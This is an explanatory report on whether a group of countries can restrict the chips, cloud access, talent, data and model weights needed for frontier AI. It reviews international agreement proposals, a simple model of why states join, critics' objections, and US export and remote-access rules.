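# Can regulation cut off the talent and compute needed for advanced AI?

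## What would it mean to cut off risky AI work?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them. A government that judges some of this work too dangerous can ban it at home, but a developer in another country may want to continue. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training any model with more than a fixed amount of computation. They thought such a halt would have to cover every country to be effective. Suppose a bloc, meaning a group of states that apply common AI rules and enforce them together, adopts this limit, and a company in a state outside the bloc wants to train a model that exceeds it. The bloc has no legal authority over that company, but it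 may still control things the company cannot do without.

Advanced AI work requires chips, data centres and electricity to run them, skilled people, methods and data. A developer that doesn't want to train a model from scratch also needs the weights of an existing one, which are the numbers it learned in training. How far a bloc can withhold each of these depends on whether it is physical, whether it can be counted, how many firms make it and how easily it can be copied. Customs officers can stop physical objects, and inspectors can check a declared holding only if there is something to count. A few governments can put pressure on every supplier if there are only three, but if anyone can copy the item, it may be impossible to withhold after the first leak.

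Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made the case for starting with chips. Compute, the processing power used to train or run a model, is in their account detectable, because large training runs need thousands of chips in big, power-hungry buildings. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others off it, and quantifiable, because chips have measurable specifications. Very few suppliers make the best ones. They graded the other inputs, and the finished model, on the same properties:

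| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Few suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Algorithms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The grades are judgements, and some of the middle ones cover very different cases. For instance, published and secret algorithms share a row, though a state can do almost nothing about published ones.

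### Chips and how to count them

Chips differ in speed, so computing power is commonly measured in H100-equivalents, named after a chip that Nvidia sells for data centres. The research group Epoch AI, in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI warns that this measure, which is based on specification sheets, tracks real performance imperfectly because some workloads make fuller use of a chip than others.

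US export rules use another measure, total processing performance or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

where MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, and the 2 is there because the industry counts each such step as two operations. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. That figure already includes the doubling, so the chip's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, more than three times the level of 4,800 at which the strictest American licensing category begins.

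The supply of new chips is extremely concentrated. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the bottlenecks: TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the sole maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A bloc that included the home states of these firms could in principle decide who gets new chips.

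Regulation would have much less control over chips already sold than over new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data in which 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips could be traced to an owning company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million were attributed to China, and the rest belonged to smaller known firms and unknown holders. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) likewise considers it much easier to track new production than to find existing chips. The high grades for compute therefore apply better to new chips than to the large stock already sold.

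A developer does not need to own chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, as owning very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies and access it over a network, which is called remote access. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Renting makes it easier for a bloc to stop a developer's work, because a cloud company can cut off a customer overnight, whereas a manufacturer cannot recall a chip it has shipped. But this works only if the cloud company knows who the customer is and answers to a government inside the bloc.

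### Buildings and electricity

Data centres and power are physical and easy to measure, but their supply is not concentrated. Nearly every state generates electricity, and a bloc cannot switch off another country's grid. They matter more because they are hard to hide. OpenAI's computing drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI compares to the consumption of 1.5 million American homes. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably identify a data centre down to about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, below which it begins to look like other buildings.

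### People

Skilled people are harder to regulate and to count. Governments can grant or refuse visas, but Sastry and colleagues note that privacy and the freedoms of thought and association rightly limit what else a state may do to steer researchers. There is also no good unit for measuring talent. Citation counts favour older researchers and vary by field, and ten engineers who have run a large training job together may be worth more than a hundred who have not. Much of what such a team knows is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working together, find hard to write down, and take with them when they move.

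The "medium" grade for concentration may be too low for the most important researchers. Barnett describes the group able to advance the frontier as relatively small, so a government might struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing. He adds that limits on human researchers would be much less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

### Methods, data and weights

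The remaining inputs are information, so anyone who has them can copy them. Published methods are already widely available. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

Unpublished methods, by contrast, can save a follower a great deal of money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how three companies divided their spending on research and development compute. The final runs that produced released models took 9.6% of it at OpenAI, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, models never released and similar work. A competitor who learns which ideas worked could skip some of that work. If followers do skip it, they should spend a larger share on final runs than the leader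 does. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu call the result inconclusive. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that the low cost often quoted for the base model of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, also excludes earlier research and experiments. That figure is $5.576 million.

Data is the input with the least concentrated supply, since much of it comes from the public internet. Developers keep their own selections secret. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2026, has public weights, but NVIDIA's description of the model lists the size, sources and labelling of its training data as undisclosed. That secrecy protects a company's commercial edge but does little to help a bloc cut off risky AI work, because a determined developer can gather a comparable collection.

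Weights contain the result of all the other inputs and are the easiest input to move. The table rates them "high" for few suppliers because only a few organisations can produce frontier weights, but that no longer helps control them once they are public. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. It was close to the frontier at release, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* reports that it came second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on one test of office-type work. Barnett regards verified deletion as an unsolved problem even for unpublished weights, because ordinary training leaves many copies on many chips and a developer cannot prove that all of them are gone.

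### Training a model and running one

Chips matter to a bloc mainly because training takes so many of them. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in it. Scher and colleagues propose a legal limit of 10^24 FLOP, called a training compute threshold. The largest run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five hundred times as much.

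An H100 chip can do at most about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second at 16-bit precision, and Denain and Wu assume that chips run at 15 to 35% of their peak speed during the main phase of training. At 35%, a training run of Grok 4's size needs about 17 million chip-days, which is about five and a half months on 100,000 H100s or close to 2,900 years on 16.

Sixteen chips are nevertheless enough to run a frontier-class model. In the summer of 2026, a user reported on Moonshot AI's model page that they had run Kimi K3 on 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips. It produced about 17 tokens (word fragments) a second for a single request and about 147 a second in total for 54 simultaneous requests, which is modest but usable. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory, so this cluster counts as 16 H100-equivalents, the largest concentration that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities.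 They allow this deliberately, to keep today's models in use, but it implies that a dangerous model of the same size could also run on unmonitored hardware once its weights had leaked or been released.

Barnett says that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes a single cluster of a few. Some strong models have needed fewer chips to train. *Dion3* (2026), a paper on training methods, reports that DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 2,048. The number needed for a given ability also falls as methods improve. Running a model for the public takes many more chips than running one copy. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate, and about half of its compute that year went to serving users. A shortage of chips would still limit how many copies a developer could run, which matters a good deal if the copies are doing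 research.

Sastry and colleagues argue that regulating the use of AI is not enough and that its development must be regulated too. Rules on use cannot reach every copy of a model, because running a copy takes little hardware and the weights can spread through release or theft. This means that a bloc has the most control over a model before training ends and may lose that control soon after.

### Four degrees of success

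The bloc could "cut off" a project by preventing it, delaying it, or keeping it smaller than the leaders' projects, with fewer experiments and fewer running copies of its AI. Or the bloc may only make the work visible, so that other governments know who is doing what and can respond.

Suppose the company outside the bloc wants 100,000 H100s to match Grok 4's training run, but the bloc's controls leak and it gets 10,000. It can still do the run, so by the first standard the controls have failed. But at the rate worked out above, the run would take about four and a half years instead of five and a half months. In practice the company would look for a method that needs less compute long before the run finished, so the true delay would be shorter, though there would still be one. The company would also have far less compute than the leaders, with less than 1% of what OpenAI had at the end of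 2025.

The value of a delay depends on what would have happened without the controls. Scher and colleagues guess that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if the United States and China both stopped, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Both estimates assume that the countries that stop withhold nothing from others, so a bloc should credit its controls only with the time they add to these delays. The six-month figure dates from November 2025 and looks like an overestimate after Kimi K3.

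The aims can also conflict. With 10,000 chips, the company is right at the size at which satellites can reliably find a data centre. If the bloc tightened its controls and held the company to 3,000, the project would be slower and weaker, but quite possibly too small for satellites to detect.

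## How could a group of countries enforce AI limits beyond its borders?

A bloc's laws bind only its own companies, ports and buyers, so without using force, it has to put pressure on a foreign developer through them. It can forbid its companies to sell chips or rent computing power to the developer, and it can refuse to buy the developer's products. If these restrictions do enough harm, the developer's home state may adopt the bloc's rules. The main proposals differ in the incentives and penalties they propose for such states, and in whether they include China in the bloc.

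### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states, leaving each state to regulate its own companies. Members would agree on minimum safety standards, and the organisation would check whether each state had put them into law and could enforce them. Certified states could trade AI products and inputs with each other. They would refuse goods from uncertified states if the supply chain used those states' AI, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to those states. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack) suggests that a few major players could start the scheme and let the trade rules draw in the rest.

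The proposal borrows from aviation, shipping and the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. The task force judges whether a country's system achieves 11 defined outcomes. Trager and colleagues want a similar test for AI because a state could easily pass a good law and not enforce it.

Regulators in each member country would require licences for models trained with more than, for example, 10^24 FLOP, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips. Licensed data centres could not serve unlicensed AI companies, which would also stop companies in uncertified states from renting the chips they could no longer import. The data centres would also have to report customers who train frontier models. Small states without the necessary experts could ask the international organisation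 to monitor companies for them.

A country that punishes a rule-breaker normally loses some trade, so each country would rather leave the punishing to others. Trager and colleagues would therefore make enforcing the trade bans a condition of certification. A member that kept selling chips to an uncertified state would risk losing its own certificate, and enforcement would continue unless members made the political effort to stop it. They admit that this stronger agreement would be harder to launch, and warn that if one of a few key markets left, others might follow until it collapsed.

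The import ban looks like the weakest part. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. Much ordinary manufacturing also now involves some AI, so customs officers would have to find out which model a foreign factory's engineers had used. The chip ban is much easier to apply because there are so few suppliers.

### Chips in return for compliance

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, puts more weight on what members would receive. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core of a club whose members regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and work together to keep non-members from obtaining high-risk systems. Members would restrict access partly through export controls on chips, which could expand to cover large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models. A member that broke the rules could be expelled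 and lose access to frontier hardware and software.

The benefits could include cheap access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity for running them, and cash. O'Keefe thinks the recipients should have a large say in what they get, since China may offer technology with fewer conditions. But he also sees a danger that a state could collect chips and weights, then leave and keep them. Providing access to a model over a network avoids this problem because the provider can end it at any time. It also makes the recipient dependent on the provider, though, which is probably what many governments most want to avoid.

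*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would bar states without a certified system of frontier regulation from importing any advanced chips.

### A ban with monitored data centres

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted goes much further, because it would stop frontier training inside the bloc as well as outside. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Developers could keep training models that existed before the agreement, but only up to 10^23 FLOP.

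Within 120 days, each member would have to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay in place under the same owners, but some smaller clusters would have to move. Members would update their chip registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use would show what the chips were doing. If inspectors could not rule out forbidden work, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

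The cluster limit helps enforce the training limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone who stayed below the cluster limit could therefore do a small run unnoticed but would struggle to finish a forbidden one, at least with today's methods.

The draft sets a presumption of denial on sales of AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to states that stay out. Even sales of ordinary advanced chips to these states would need authorisation. Non-members could still remotely use chips inside the bloc, where inspectors could see what they were running. Scher and colleagues mention banning remote access as a further option. Leaving it open is less harsh on non-members, but it also gives them less reason to join.

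If a non-member still tried to build superintelligence, meaning AI able to outthink and overpower humanity, members could impose sanctions, freeze assets and refuse visas. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its hardware. The draft bases this on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter. Members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression, but that promise would not bind the non-member being attacked. A member may attack first and face review afterwards by an executive council. The council initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus, so either could block a finding against itself.

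Taiwan, home to the chipmaker TSMC, needs special treatment because its status is disputed. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues concede that such barriers can fail. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

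Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how a similar cap on training should end. The paper assumes that the NATO states and China sign, while some non-signatories keep a much smaller but non-negligible ability to develop frontier AI. Finke considers this assumption pessimistic and thinks it more likely that every state able to host frontier AI development would sign. In this scenario, no signatory can switch off another's chips, so a great power would comply mainly because a violation would damage its reputation.

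Finke recommends a five-year term that the parties could extend by two years. In extraordinary circumstances, they could withdraw on four months' notice. This notice period is meant to let signatories stay ahead if a non-signatory that was well behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so signatories would need to be free of the agreement within that time. Without such a competitor, Finke would not recommend a withdrawal clause.

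Scher and colleagues would try to stop an outsider's project, whereas Finke would let the signatories resume their own work, so one determined non-member could restart the race for everyone. Finke also assumes a bloc of NATO and China, which leaves out Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. That bloc would contain ASML and Micron, but not TSMC, Samsung or SK Hynix, so it would need at least South Korea and Taiwan to cooperate before it could control the supply of new chips.

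### Selling to the bloc's customers

A bloc can also regulate foreign developers by setting conditions for selling to its customers, even if it controls no chips. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. If making a separate European version costs more than complying everywhere, the company may follow the European rules worldwide, an outcome lawyers call the Brussels Effect. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold give the example of Apple, which switched its phones to USB-C charging worldwide after the EU required it.

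They doubt that the AI Act will have the same effect, at least soon. Apple and Meta have delayed or avoided launching some of their newest AI models in Europe, and Google and Meta earlier left China instead of accepting its censorship rules. Withdrawal may be a good outcome for a government that only wants to protect its own consumers, but it does little for a bloc that wants to prevent dangerous training, because the developer can keep training and sell elsewhere. A project that relies on state funding, or that keeps its model for internal use, does not need European customers.

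These rules don't cover most military work. The EU act excludes systems that developers place on the market exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found comparable exclusions across the countries it covered. Trager and colleagues also limit their proposal to civilian AI because they expect military arms control to take longer.

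### Would a non-member join?

All of these designs depend on the choice facing a government outside the bloc. In a simple model, it stays out if

G > C + T + p × F

where G is what it expects to gain from developing AI freely, C is the value of the chips it would lose for ordinary uses such as running existing models, and T is the trade it would lose. The last term is the expected penalty, which is the probability p of a penalty multiplied by its cost F.

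Suppose a hypothetical country with a middle-sized economy estimates a 25% chance of a penalty that would cost it $20 billion, making the expected penalty $5 billion. The table compares a bloc that includes every major chip supplier with one that lacks a large supplier. In the second case, the outside supplier can replace 60% of the lost chips.

| Billions of dollars a year | All suppliers inside | One large supplier outside |
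|---|---|---|
| Gain from free development | 20 | 30 |
| Lost chips | 20 | 8 |
| Lost trade | 10 | 10 |
| Expected penalty | 5 | 5 |
| Total cost of staying out | 35 | 23 |
| Decision | Joins | Stays out |

The outside supplier makes exclusion less harmful and free development more valuable, since development also needs chips. Both effects matter in this example, because if the gain from free development had stayed at 20, the state would still have joined by a small margin.

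To bring the state back with penalties alone, the bloc would have to raise the expected penalty from $5 billion to more than $12 billion. It could do this by making a $20 billion penalty more than 60% likely, or by keeping the 25% chance and threatening more than $48 billion. Alternatively, it could offer members benefits worth more than $7 billion a year that a state would lose by staying out. That may well cost less than making such a large threat credible, which is a good argument for O'Keefe's emphasis on sharing benefits.

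The model so far leaves out the danger that the technology poses to the state itself. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that, under certain conditions, a moratorium on superintelligence is in a state's own interest. Suppose the government in the example believes that its own programme would add one percentage point a year to the chance of a disaster costing it $1 trillion. This expected loss reduces the gain by $10 billion, so the state joins even with the outside supplier. If the government puts the added risk at a tenth of a point, the state stays out.

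A government may also believe that someone else will build the dangerous system anyway, so its own restraint would add little safety. Critics of a moratorium emphasize this point. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* recounts how the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed to Alibaba's chief executive, who announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment soon after a public call to prohibit it. The numbers in the table are made up, but the disagreement over whether someone else will build the system anyway is real, and I suspect no chip policy could settle it.

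### The rival supplier

China is the obvious outside supplier for a bloc built around the United States and its allies. O'Keefe wrote in 2024 that China was trying to build an independent chip industry, and that success would affect how much power his club had over non-members. He left open whether non-democracies could join. Scher and colleagues avoid much of the problem by making China a founder, but that requires the United States and China to agree, and they have the most to lose from stopping.

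An American plan gave some idea of how other states might react. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups by their access to chips. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the Trump administration intended to repeal it before it took effect. CSIS, a Washington think tank, judged in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term because it was at least one to two generations behind. But CSIS warned that countries in the middle group would resent a system designed to keep them behind the frontier. They might try to win promotion to the top group, move closer to China, or work together to build a less advanced AI industry of their own.

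That third possibility would be a commercial loss for the United States, though a bloc concerned only with the most dangerous systems might accept it, because mid-level chips in many countries are less worrying than frontier training in one. But a new chip industry can improve, and each customer helps pay for its next generation of chips. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advised the United States to avoid acting alone on chips when alternative suppliers exist.

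### Koonin's objections

The physicist and former US energy official Steven Koonin thinks most of this effort is misdirected. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), he argues that limits on development are hard to verify, conflict with national self-interest and sacrifice benefits.

Nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants and fissile material. Koonin sees nothing comparable to look for in AI, because the methods are public, the weights are easy to copy, and a developer needs only "a credit card and a cloud account". He says an outside observer couldn't distinguish training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented chips from forecasting the weather.

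This seems too strong for frontier training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token of data. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take more than 12 years on 16 H100s at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. A developer in a hurry would have to rent a large cluster, and the cloud company can find out who the customer is. Koonin is right about weights, and he has a point about the difficulty of telling permitted work from forbidden work on the same chips. The proposal by Scher and colleagues would at first need inspectors with continuing physical access, and they think reliable monitoring built into the chips would take two to five years to develop.

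Koonin illustrates the problem of self-interest with climate agreements, which have fallen far short of their aims. Cheating on an AI agreement would be more tempting because AI also brings military power. He expects such an agreement to hold back the wrong countries, because democracies would comply visibly while closed states cheated.

Trade penalties are meant to change that calculation. Trager and colleagues cite research suggesting that treaties enforced through trade and finance are the most likely to achieve their objectives. The Paris climate agreement has no such penalties. Koonin himself accepts that pressure from the United States and its allies slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. He considers this a limited success because it did not prevent proliferation, but delay may be very useful to a bloc that needs time. His objection is stronger against Finke's scenario, which relies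 mainly on reputation, because a state that cheats in secret keeps its reputation until someone finds out.

The remaining problem is that AI is useful, so halting its development could slow progress on cancer diagnosis, drugs and crops. Few voters feel a comparable loss when their country goes without nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues would keep today's models in use and make exceptions for areas such as medical technology and self-driving cars, which would reduce the immediate loss. But they think the halt might last decades, so the missed improvements would add up.

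Koonin also says that public opposition in the United States is overwhelmingly about how companies and governments use AI, and hardly about whether the country should develop it. But *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The question did not cover what they would give up for this, so the poll is weak evidence about how long support would last.

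Koonin would instead require American developers to open their safety records to a government body, strengthen defences against AI-enabled attacks, and fund research into how models work. He would keep the United States at the frontier of AI and seek international agreements only on narrow dangers, such as AI-designed biological weapons. These measures are easier to achieve than a bloc, and most would also be useful alongside one. But they would not stop a company outside the bloc from completing its training run, so they can replace a bloc only if the world could tolerate the resulting model.

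### Lax members and regulatory arbitrage

Even inside a bloc, companies can move an activity to the country with the weakest regulator, a practice called regulatory arbitrage. Koonin notes that banks cannot easily do this because they depend on charters, deposit insurance and a central bank, whereas an AI developer could relocate, spread its work over several countries or release its weights. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, singled out whether developers can change jurisdiction as an important open question about American rules.

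Under a chip club, a company that moves to a non-member country loses its supply of chips, which makes AI developers dependent in somewhat the way banks are. The club is less effective against a company that moves to a lenient member country, because the company can still buy chips there.

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe the problem as a game. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government either tightens enforcement or tolerates the evasion, and a company under enough pressure may leave. When several governments are involved, they also compete for investment, and companies can use one to extract concessions from another. Lancieri et al. say that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so blocked enforcement of EU data-protection law. A bloc should fear roughly the same outcome from a member with strict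 AI laws and a large, profitable AI industry.

Common rules reduce the opportunities for regulatory arbitrage, but countries with different interests may refuse to adopt them. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects this trade-off to encourage clubs of like-minded countries, but warns that the high stakes also push governments towards isolation. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, summarising that work, predict that states will cooperate where it benefits them but guard their independence over matters such as computing infrastructure. The bloc would need their cooperation most on computing infrastructure.

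O'Keefe expects some member governments to loosen their laws to attract money and talent, or to enforce them leniently against a national champion for security reasons. Inspections, reviews by other members and the threat of expulsion can help against a small state. They seem much less effective against a country that makes the chips, since expelling it would create a chip supplier outside the bloc. O'Keefe adds that states may find it harder to accept limits on their own AI projects than on private companies. A bloc with a military exemption would not require them to accept such limits.

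## What do today's chip and cloud rules forbid?

No bloc of this kind exists yet. The nearest thing in force is the American system of export controls, which requires a government licence before goods, software or know-how go to certain places, people or uses. A bloc would use the same method, but the American system has a narrower purpose than the proposals above. The United States wants to keep advanced chips away from China and other countries under an American arms embargo, and its export rules don't limit the size of model that an American or French company may train.

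### How American law reaches a foreign factory

Nvidia designs its AI chips in California and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Another company may build them into servers in a third country and ship them to a fourth, so the chips may never enter the United States. American export law still covers them, mainly through the foreign direct product rule. This rule applies to a foreign-made item going to certain destinations or buyers if its maker used certain American technology or software to produce it, or produced it in a plant whose major equipment was made with such technology. Advanced chip plants generally depend on American machines and design software, so the rule can apply even to a chip that a Chinese company designed.

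An older test, the *de minimis* rule, is based on components instead. A foreign product that contains American parts is normally exempt if they make up less than a set share of its value, usually 25%. The foreign direct product rule has no such minimum and can cover a chip even if it contains no American parts.

The American government has widened the rule several times. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, extended the advanced-chip version, which had covered China, to many more countries. The bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) applied the same principle to some foreign-made chipmaking equipment. The chip version now covers every destination.

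However, American officials can't stop a lorry in Malaysia. The rule works because the United States can cut off a company that disobeys from American machines, software and customers, and a company like TSMC would find it very hard to operate without them. This is much the same threat that O'Keefe's club would make, except that the United States makes it alone.

The threat works only while chipmakers need American equipment, so allied control of chipmaking tools matters a great deal. ASML is Dutch, and several other important toolmakers are Japanese. If they could supply a Chinese plant with machines free of American technology, the plant could make AI chips with much less risk from American law. The United States can try to claim jurisdiction over those machines too, but that gives the toolmakers a reason to stop using American parts, and their governments may resent it. A Dutch export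 ban avoids both problems because Dutch officials enforce it under Dutch law.

The United States already rewards allies for matching its export controls. *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies*, a note from the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes worldwide American controls on tools for making advanced chips and a licence exception, called "implemented export controls", that spares countries with equivalent controls from some licensing. This exception is a small, existing version of the bargain in the club proposals.

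### What each rule closed or reopened

The US Bureau of Industry and Security issued its first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They required licences to send advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to China. They also restricted chipmaking equipment and some work by Americans for Chinese chip plants.

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it both computed quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia therefore made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections and nearly the same computing power for AI, and legally sold it in China. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on these chips. The October 2023 rules dropped the connection-speed test and relied on total processing performance (TPP) and on how densely a chip packs its computing power.

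They also added a headquarters test. Since 17 November 2023, an exporter has needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in an embargoed country or Macau, even if the chips are going elsewhere. Otherwise a Chinese company could have taken delivery through a subsidiary in, say, Singapore. The bureau would presume denial for shipments to China and approval for most other buyers in the newly covered countries.

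Companies had complained about the 2022 rule, and the bureau's replies illustrate the trade-offs. One commenter said only a small group of specialists could understand the rule, so cautious firms would give up legal trade. The bureau disagreed but simplified some of the calculations. A member of Congress passed on a warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones, and the bureau said it shared the concern about acting alone. Others wanted more time to prepare, but the bureau answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. That seems right for physical goods, and a bloc that announced its limits a year ahead would also give buyers time to stockpile.

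The Biden administration's three-group plan of January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule, went much further by requiring licences for advanced chips worldwide. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the aim was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying buyers and countries that accepted security conditions. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but that month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce it, after protests from industry and American allies.

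The next change reopened direct sales to China. On 8 December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 there in return for a 25% fee to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the bureau replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X fall below both limits.

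This was a large concession, because the H200 has the same TPP as the H100, about 15,800, and the new ceiling is about a third above that. The bureau can still refuse a licence, so the policy does not guarantee any sale. But replacing a near-total ban with a fee makes compute more expensive for Chinese developers without cutting them off, and a well-funded developer might gladly pay it.

The Diffusion Rule had moved the headquarters test for the most powerful chips into its new worldwide licence requirement. When the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped enforcing that requirement, it unintentionally gave exporters reason to wonder whether a Chinese subsidiary in an unrestricted country could buy those chips freely. The bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, clarified that it could not, because the headquarters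 test predated the Diffusion Rule and the bureau still enforced it. But the guidance came a year after the doubt arose, and it let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had until further notice.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could still rent the use of chips that could not be sold to them without a licence. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to an opinion that the bureau gave in January 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014, which said that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. A Malaysian data centre could therefore buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a Chinese developer without breaking American export rules.

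The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of this gap. It took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, which binds companies while the government is still collecting comments. Comments close on 19 January 2027. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI, so the rule applies to ordinary AI chips.

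The bureau put the licence requirement on the chips rather than redefining renting as an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips abroad needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies from embargoed countries or Macau. More than 20 countries are embargoed, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The headquarters test again decides which companies count. Sellers and data centres have to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership from those countries.

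Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, shows that the licence requirement still applies to a chip after its sale. Suppose a data centre in Dubai buys 2,000 H100s for local customers and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. That change of use requires a licence, even if the current owner bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with the original exporter. A server maker also cannot use the *de minimis* rule to avoid the requirement by arguing that American chips are only a small part of its product.

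The control seems to leave out data centres inside the United States, because it applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries. The bureau describes it as a restriction on overseas data centres. If that reading is correct, the rule pushes large Chinese customers towards data centres in the United States, where the government can more easily find out what they are doing, but it does not stop them from training there.

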